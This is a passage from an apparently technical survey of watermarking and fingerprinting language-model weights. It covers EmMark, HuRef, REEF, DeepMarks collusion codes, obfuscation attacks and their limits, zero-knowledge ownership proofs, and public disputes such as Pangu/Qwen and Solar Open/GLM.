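Companies often quantize a model to run it on a phone or laptop, storing each weight as an 8-bit or 4-bit integer multiplied by a shared step size. Rounding the weights this way can erase a faint mark. In *EmMark*, Zhang and Koushanfar (2024) tested SpecMark, an earlier scheme for full-precision models, on quantized models and recovered none of the watermark's bits.

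EmMark adds 1 to an integer to write one value of a bit and subtracts 1 to write the other. Because 4 bits allow so few levels, it has to choose the weights carefully. It gives each one the score

S = 0.5/|W| + 0.5·max(A)/(A − min(A)),

where W is the integer, A is the strength of activation in its channel, and the maximum and minimum are over all channels. Low scores are best. They go to large integers, which a change of 1 alters relatively little, and to channels that matter to the model, which a thief can't disturb without doing damage. If activations range from 0 to 10, an integer of 5 in a channel with activation 8 scores 0.1 + 0.625 = 0.725. An integer of 2 in the most active channel scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the 5 is slightly better.

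The owner picks positions at random from the best-scoring weights in each layer. The activations used for scoring come from the full-precision model, which the thief doesn't have. The verifier reads the mark by recomputing the positions and subtracting the original integer weights from the suspect model's.

Zhang and Koushanfar marked models with 125 million to 70 billion weights, using 300 bits per layer in the 8-bit models and 40 in the 4-bit ones. They read back every bit correctly, and the models predicted text as well as before. The choice of weights matters. In the 4-bit version of OPT-2.7B, marking random positions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14.61 to 27.88, while EmMark left it at 14.61.

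In one removal test, the thief changed up to 500 random weights per layer, and more than 99% of the bits survived. This is weak evidence for the scoring rule, because even the smallest marked layers of this model have more than six million weights. With 40 marked weights in such a layer, 500 random changes have about a 1 in 300 chance of hitting any of them. In the other, better test, the thief ran EmMark's own procedure with different settings and changed 300 weights per layer. More than 95% of the bits survived, even though the model's accuracy had fallen below 20%.

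Zhang and Koushanfar did not test pruning or fine-tuning. They argue that pruning a quantized model breaks it, and that people fine-tune such models by adding small extra matrices, which does not change the integers. But a thief could convert the integers back to floating-point numbers, train the model and quantize it again. EmMark also locates the marked weights by position, so reordering the weights scrambles the message. An owner with the original integers could probably restore the order. A matrix inserted between query and key would be harder to undo, because the thief would have to round the affected weights again, and a mark that changes each weight by only one quantization step might not survive.

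### Comparing models that carry no mark

Many language models are already public without a watermark, so their owners can only compare weights or activations. Zeng and colleagues began by joining all of a model's weights into one long list. The list for LLaMA-7B had a cosine similarity of at least 99.5% with the lists for ten models derived from it, and at most 1.5% with those for four unrelated models of the same size. When they trained a derived model to reduce this similarity, its performance fell to the level of guessing.

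Reordering the neurons also destroys the similarity without harming the model. HuRef therefore compares three products, XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ, XW_VW_OXᵀ and XW₁W₂Xᵀ, from each of the last two blocks. X holds the embedding vectors of a fixed set of rare tokens, which later training changes least. The matrices that a thief inserts and any reorderings cancel out in these products. The similarity was between 91% and 100% for the derived models and at most 3.2% for the unrelated ones. The owner can also turn these products into a picture of a dog and publish it with a cryptographic proof, so people can compare models without seeing their weights.

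One change in the table can still alter these products. In the small network, the product of the weight matrices is (−1, 4). Suppose a normalization layer comes first. The thief can multiply its second scale by 100 and divide the weights on the second input by 100. The outputs don't change, but the product becomes (−1, 0.04), and its cosine similarity to the original falls to 0.28. Multiplying the scales into W₁ before taking the product would prevent this.

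*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the models' hidden vectors instead. It feeds the same 200 or so texts to both models. For each model, it calculates how similar the hidden vectors are for every pair of texts, then uses CKA to measure how well the two sets of similarities agree. This works even if the models have different widths. At one layer of Llama-2-7B, the CKA score was 0.997 for derived models and 0.222 for unrelated ones. The next table gives some of the paper's comparisons with HuRef.

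| Suspect model | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Llama-2 fine-tuned on 13 billion tokens | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Llama-2 fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | 0.226 | 0.996 |
| Llama-2 pruned to 1.3 billion weights, then trained further | 0.351 | 0.968 |
| Llama-2, reordered | 0.192 | 1.000 |
| Mistral, reordered | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Qwen-1.5, reordered | 0.991 | 1.000 |

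REEF is clearly steadier under long training, but the gap is less significant than it looks. HuRef's scores for unrelated models are close to zero, so even 0.226 stands out. Zhang and colleagues write that reordering defeats HuRef, but their figures show this only for Llama-2. Reordering shouldn't change the products at all, so the 0.192 probably comes from a reordering that was not applied to every matrix.

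REEF can reportedly trace a model called FuseChat to three much larger models that contributed to it, with scores of 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991. The same table lists identical scores for three pruned versions of Llama-2, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

CKA is weak against a thief who scales neurons by different factors, but this matters less in a transformer if the verifier compares the hidden vectors passed between blocks. The thief can't scale one entry of those vectors independently, because layer normalization divides by the vector's overall size, so every other entry would change too. Zhang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a model to lower its REEF score, which made the model unusable.

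*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compared both methods on 48 modified models from six families, and both identified the right base model every time. Two black-box fingerprints succeeded in only 52% and 58% of cases. The white-box test involved finding the closest base model, which is easier than deciding whether a suspect model derives from any of them.

Newer fingerprints try to work without input texts. *AWM* pairs up the dimensions of two models and compares their weight matrices with a form of CKA. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each weight matrix W. It fits a curve to the largest eigenvalues and compares how the curve's steepness varies from block to block. Llama 3.1 and a model derived from it, Tulu 3, had nearly identical curves. Reordering, rotation and scaling by a common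 factor provably don't change the steepness, but the proof doesn't cover a matrix between value and output that stretches some directions more than others.

### Whether dummy neurons work in a transformer

The algebra of dummy neurons carries over directly to feed-forward blocks. Such a block computes the sum of s(x·aⱼ)cⱼ over its neurons, where s is the activation function, aⱼ is a column of W₁ and cⱼ is a row of W₂. Cliques and splits work as before, with a as the incoming weights and c as the outgoing ones. LLaMA uses gated neurons, which multiply in a second weighted sum:

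output = Σⱼ s(x·aⱼ)(x·bⱼ)cⱼ.

Cliques and splits still work here if the neurons in each group share both a and b.

A thief can also restructure attention heads without changing the model's output, because the model adds the heads' outputs together. The thief can split a head into two copies whose output matrices sum to the original, or add two heads that are identical except for their opposite output matrices, so that their outputs cancel.

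Adding 20% more neurons to a language model's feed-forward block increases the block's weights by 20%, because only its inner width changes. The same widening can add 44% to the weights of a convolutional layer in the middle of an image network.

However, dummy neurons are harder to disguise in a language model than in an image network. In an image network, the thief hides a clique by splitting neurons in the layer before it. In a language model, a feed-forward block takes its input from the hidden vector that all blocks share, so the thief can't split that input for one block alone. The copies of a gated neuron therefore keep identical columns a, which a verifier can search for. To hide them, the thief would have to widen the hidden vector throughout the model. In LLaMA, the thief can do this by adding entries that are always zero, giving the dummy neurons different weights on those entries,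 and correcting the normalization scales for the larger width. Dummy heads are easier to disguise, because the thief can insert a different matrix between value and output in each copy.

Dummy neurons affect the methods differently:

- **EmMark and marks written as permutations** depend on the position of neurons, so the verifier has to remove the added ones first.
- **The query-key mark** is safe from extra feed-forward neurons. But W_QW_Kᵀ, taken over all heads together, is a sum over heads, and a dummy head adds its own term to the sum even if its output is zero.
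- **HuRef's** query-key product has the same problem. Its feed-forward product survives cliques and splits, which add nothing to W₁W₂. But a ReLU neuron with a bias so negative that it never becomes active can still change the product, as the inactive neuron did in the small network.
- **REEF** should be unaffected by all of these, because the hidden vectors between blocks stay the same.

These conclusions come from algebra, and the dummy-neuron experiments by Yan and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues don't test them, because both teams worked mainly with image networks. The recovery method Canon treats attention and layer normalization as barriers that its corrections can't cross, so its perfect recovery rate on convolutional networks doesn't carry over to language models. Canon's way of merging proportional neurons should still work inside a plain feed-forward block, which lies between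 two such barriers. Gated blocks would need a new rule that compares both sets of incoming weights, and dummy heads would need a procedure that compares whole heads.

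## Tracing redistributed copies and using the mark in a dispute

When a licensed model turns up on a public website, the owner usually knows the model is theirs and wants to know who passed it on. To find out, the owner must have embedded a different message in each recipient's copy and recorded who received which one. The message in the leaked copy then points to one recipient.

The standards organization MPAI has published a technical specification for this kind of tracking (MPAI, 2026). It distinguishes the trainer of a network from the tracker, who supplies the marking technology, and the distributor, who passes on marked copies. It classifies anyone who modifies a marked network as an attacker, even a paying customer who only fine-tunes it. Customers routinely fine-tune, prune and quantize their copies, so the message has to survive these changes.

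A match identifies a recipient's copy but doesn't prove that the recipient leaked it. Someone may have stolen the file from them. The owner also knows every recipient's message and could fake a leak by embedding one in a fresh copy. Having a neutral party assign and embed the messages would protect recipients against such false accusations by the owner.

### When recipients average their copies

Two recipients who work together can average their weights, which blurs both messages. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) introduced a code that still identifies them. It multiplies a layer's averaged weights by a secret matrix, as Uchida's scheme does, but keeps the sizes of the results as well as their signs. A second secret matrix turns these results into one score for each position in the recipient's code. In an intact copy, the score is about +1 for a 1 and about −1 for a 0. The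 owner counts any score above 0.85 as a 1.

These steps use only multiplication and addition, so averaging two copies also averages their scores. In an example with seven recipients, numbers 6 and 7 collude:

| Copy | Scores | Code read |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient 6 | 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1 | 1100110 |
| Recipient 7 | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1 | 1110001 |
| Average of the two | 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 1100000 |

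When two recipients collude, a 1 survives only where both their codes have a 1. Each of the seven codes has three 0s, although the published table shows only two in the fourth code, apparently a misprint. Any two codes share exactly one 0 position, so two colluders always leave two 1s. Each of the 21 possible pairs of positions matches exactly one of the 21 possible pairs of recipients. The method fails with three colluders because at most one 1 is left, and at least four different trios would fit the result.

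Longer codes can support more recipients or identify more colluders. A code with v positions and k zeros per recipient supports v(v − 1)/(k(k − 1)) recipients and identifies up to k − 1 colluders. With 31 positions, the owner can serve 31 recipients and identify up to five colluders, or serve 155 recipients and identify up to two.

Chen and colleagues tested the version for 31 recipients on a digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 10,000 random groups of colluders for each group size. They identified every colluder in groups of up to five and accused nobody else. In larger groups they caught a smaller share of the colluders, eventually 19%, and made some false accusations. Fine-tuning the averaged copy, or pruning up to 99% of its weights, did not lower the limit of five. The CIFAR-10 network scored 92.03% with the mark and 91.99% after the same fine-tuning without it.

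They report marking the first convolutional layer. Averaging its weights gives nine numbers in the digit network and should give 27 in the other. Neither is enough to set 31 scores independently, so they may have averaged the weights differently from their description. They tested collusion only by averaging copies equally, although colluders could favor one copy in the average or take different layers from different copies.

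An owner with room for a long message may not need a special code to trace colluders. Suppose each recipient's copy carries 256 random bits, and five recipients average their copies. If the marks are equally strong, each bit in the averaged copy follows the majority of the five, so each colluder's message matches about 69% of the bits, or 176. The chance that an innocent recipient's message matches at least that many is less than one in 100 million.

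An owner who has stored every released copy can also compare the weights directly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that estimates which public language models went into a merged one, and in what proportions. It subtracts one candidate's weights from those of the merged model and the other candidates, then finds the mixture of the candidates' differences that best fits the merged model's difference. Suppose the small network's outgoing weights are (1, 2, −1) in the original, (1.1, 2, −1) in one recipient's copy and (1, 2.1, −1) in another's. If the leaked copy has (1.05, 2.05, −1), it differs from the original by (0.05, 0.05, 0), which is half of the first recipient's difference plus half of the second's.

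For one merged model with a published recipe, the tool's estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. But adding an irrelevant candidate always improves the fit slightly. On a scale where an exact merge scores nearly 1, a model with only one real parent can score about 0.25, so the tool reports a merge only when the score is at least 0.30. An owner looking for colluders would need similar caution. The copies would also differ much less from one another than ordinary fine-tuned models do, which might make the estimates less accurate.

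### Tracing a restructured copy

DeepMarks was not among the nine schemes that Yan and colleagues attacked with dummy neurons, but it would probably fare badly against that attack. If the mark is in the first layer, reordering neurons should do no harm, because that layer's inputs are the image's colors and its outputs are averaged. But dividing every neuron's incoming weights by 5 would shrink a score of 1 to 0.2, and the owner would read only zeros. Dummy neurons in the same layer would add random weights to the average.

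In the closest test, Riaño and colleagues recovered 20 different messages from reordered copies of SpikeGPT, but they used single copies and did not average copies together.

Some schemes for language models write the message as a permutation of neurons, so averaging copies with different messages changes the model's answers. If one recipient has the small network in its original order and another has it in reverse, averaging the files gives outgoing weights of 0, 2 and 0. The answers for (1, 1) and (0, 1) become 4 and 6 instead of 3 and 5. To avoid this, colluders would first have to align their copies, but anyone who can do that can also shuffle the neurons again and erase the message.

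### From public answers to the weights

The literature generally assumes that the owner first gathers evidence from the suspect model's public answers, then uses it to seek access to the weights through a court or an agreement. If the weights are already public, the owner can skip this process. In the disputes over Pangu and Solar Open, described below, outsiders compared weights that anyone could download.

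When the file is private, the verifier has to make sure that the suspect hands over the network it uses. The verifier can send new inputs to both the disclosed file and the public service and compare the answers. This catches a substitute network, but not a suspect who restructures the real one before handing it over, since structural obfuscation keeps every answer the same. A request for access should therefore also cover earlier stored versions and training records. The verifier should hash all the files it receives so that neither side can replace them unnoticed.

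The owner has to give the verifier the key, the message, the dated registration, the released copy and the software for matching and reading. This is a lot to disclose, especially if the suspect's experts are entitled to check the work.

### What a reading gives away

A thief who learns the key knows which changes to the weights will damage the mark most. In the small network, the first row of the key is (1, −1, 0) and gives a 0. Changing the outgoing weights from (1, 2, −1) to (1.5, 1.5, −1) turns that 0 into a 1. Someone without the key would have to disturb the weights in many directions at once.

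*Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) notes that evidence from a first ownership check can help a thief defeat a second one. The problem is worse with many recipients. DeepMarks uses the same secret matrices for everyone, so an owner who reveals them to expose one leak lets all the other recipients erase their codes. Separate marks with separate keys would let the owner disclose one key per dispute and keep the rest secret.

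The simplest protection is a trusted third party, such as a court-appointed expert, who receives the key and the suspect network and reports only the result. The expert can also repair a restructured network before reading the watermark. But both sides have to trust the expert, who might follow the procedure and still keep the information it reveals. An outsider could also eavesdrop on the exchange.

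A zero-knowledge proof relies less on trust. It lets someone show others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *ZKROWNN* (2023) applied this to watermarks, with expert witnesses in mind. It turns the reading procedure, which includes running the network on secret inputs and deciding whether the mark is there, into a fixed set of equations. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that a one-time setup produces a proving key for these equations. In a dispute, the owner uses this key and the secret inputs to compute a short proof, which anyone can check with a public key.

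Three difficulties remain:

- Whoever computes the proof needs both the owner's secret and the suspect's weights. This is easy with a public file, but otherwise one side has to hand something over.
- The proof hides the key, so nobody can inspect it for signs of forgery. The equations must therefore also check that the key matches the code registered before the dispute.
- The equations assume layers of a particular size, and one dummy neuron is enough to break that assumption. The owner would have to repair the network first, or prove in zero knowledge that the repairs were legitimate.

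### Mistral's leaked model

The Mistral leak of January 2024 is a rare public case in which a company mentioned a watermark. In a January 31 post reproduced by VentureBeat and Dataconomy (2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the leaked model, Miqu 70b, as a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers.

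Mensch did not explain in the post what kind of watermark it was, whether each customer had a different one, or whether it helped to identify the source. The watermark could have been a pattern in the text the model generates rather than a message in its weights. Nobody was contesting Mistral's ownership, so the company had no need to publish a reading of the watermark. The case is evidence that at least one developer marks the models it gives to customers, but it is little evidence of how well such marks work.

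### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On July 4, 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The evidence was a comparison of the two models' weights and did not involve an embedded watermark. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices. This gave them four curves per model, with one point per layer, and they calculated how closely the two models' curves agreed.

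The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. The accusers compared twelve models, and most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward weights had similar curves too. Zhang (2025) reports that the accusers also pointed to a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab also said it followed open-source license requirements. That could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse code without reusing weights.

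The correlation is suspicious but is not proof. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, and twelve models are a small sample for judging how unusual 0.927 is. If the curves change smoothly with depth, neighboring points are not independent, so a high correlation is less surprising than it would be with the same number of independent points. Yoon and colleagues call a coincidence extremely unlikely but don't calculate a probability.

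A low correlation would not have cleared Huawei either, because anyone can multiply one layer's value matrix by 3 and divide its output matrix by 3 without changing the model's answers. This moves a point on two of the curves. The dispute was never clearly resolved. Bin Adil and Aamir write that the accusers' analysis disappeared from the internet and that no neutral party could repeat it.

A mark in Qwen's weights could have provided better evidence, but only if it had survived any later training. Huawei reports training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, whereas the mark in a language model's query-key product was tested against fine-tuning on 100,000 examples.

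### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

A comparison of weights led to a false accusation six months later. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project that required models trained from scratch, and one team was about to be eliminated. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' normalization layers.

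Upstage held a public session the next day and showed its training logs and checkpoints (versions saved during training). Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that these layers make up only 0.0004% of the model and look similar in any language model. He also said that only 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary overlapped with the other model's. Ko apologized on January 3 for going public before checking further.

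Ko had relied on cosine similarity, which is misleading here because normalization scales start at 1 and mostly stay positive. The lists (0.8, 1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.95 although one rises where the other falls. Their correlation, which is computed after subtracting each list's average, is −1.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction and withdrew the earlier technical conclusion:

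| Pair of models | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3, fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An unrelated model would have given an even higher score than Solar Open did, so running this control first would have prevented the accusation. Kim also overstated his case when he argued that the remaining 99.9996% of the model was completely different, since the small size of the normalization layers is not evidence about the other weights. The training records were much better evidence. Sionic AI itself concludes only that normalization layers can't settle the question, and recommends methods such as HuRef and REEF.

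Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to treat a false accusation as worse than a missed copy. It names a parent model only if the estimated probability is at least 90%, and it prints the scores of unrelated models next to the suspect's. In a test on 15 public models with documented origins, it correctly identified the parent of all 13 that had one and raised no false alarms in 107 other comparisons. The actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 3% per comparison, which matters because the tool compares each suspect with 37 base models.

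### What a court has accepted

No published court ruling appears to have depended on a white-box watermark, and no court or government appears to have issued guidance on how to weigh one as evidence. MPAI's specification covers the technology but not legal proof. In the closest ruling, which concerned two cartoon filters for photos and videos, the court compared the models directly.

Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched its filter in June 2020, and a company called Yiruike launched a similar one less than two months later. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan, claiming that Yiruike had copied the model's structure and weights. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling in Douyin's favor. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court found the two models nearly identical in architecture and convolutional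 layer data.

The court considered whether Yiruike could have accessed the model, how similar the structure and weights were, and whether there was evidence of independent development. It judged direct copying highly probable and held that Yiruike had to bear the consequences of not providing enough evidence to the contrary, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). In September 2025, China's Supreme People's Court included the case in a list meant to help other courts rule consistently.

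This is encouraging for owners because the court accepted a comparison of weights and expected the accused company to answer it. But the similarity was apparently obvious. If Yiruike had added dummy neurons and shuffled the channels, an expert would have had to undo these changes and then convince the court that the repairs had not created the match. A registered watermark could then have served as a second piece of evidence.

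Proving that a model was copied also doesn't establish which law, if any, the copying broke. The Beijing court protected Douyin's model under the law against unfair competition but not under copyright law. Courts elsewhere may rule differently, and a license that permits reuse could make the copying lawful.

### Locking the weights to approved hardware

A watermark is useful only after someone has copied the model, whereas encrypting the weights is meant to make the copied file useless. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such system, Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026. The customer receives encrypted weights. Before each launch, the customer's hardware must prove to a key service that it and the software running on it meet the developer's conditions. The service releases the decryption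 key only after this check, and the developer can withdraw access later.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence in an ordinary program and skips the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. Physical attacks on such chips are possible, and the key service can't distinguish a legitimate signature from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from the hardware.

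This kind of encryption can't protect openly released weights, and it doesn't stop customers from training another model on the protected model's answers. An attacker who obtains the decrypted weights also copies any watermark in them, so developers who lock their models to hardware still have a reason to watermark them.
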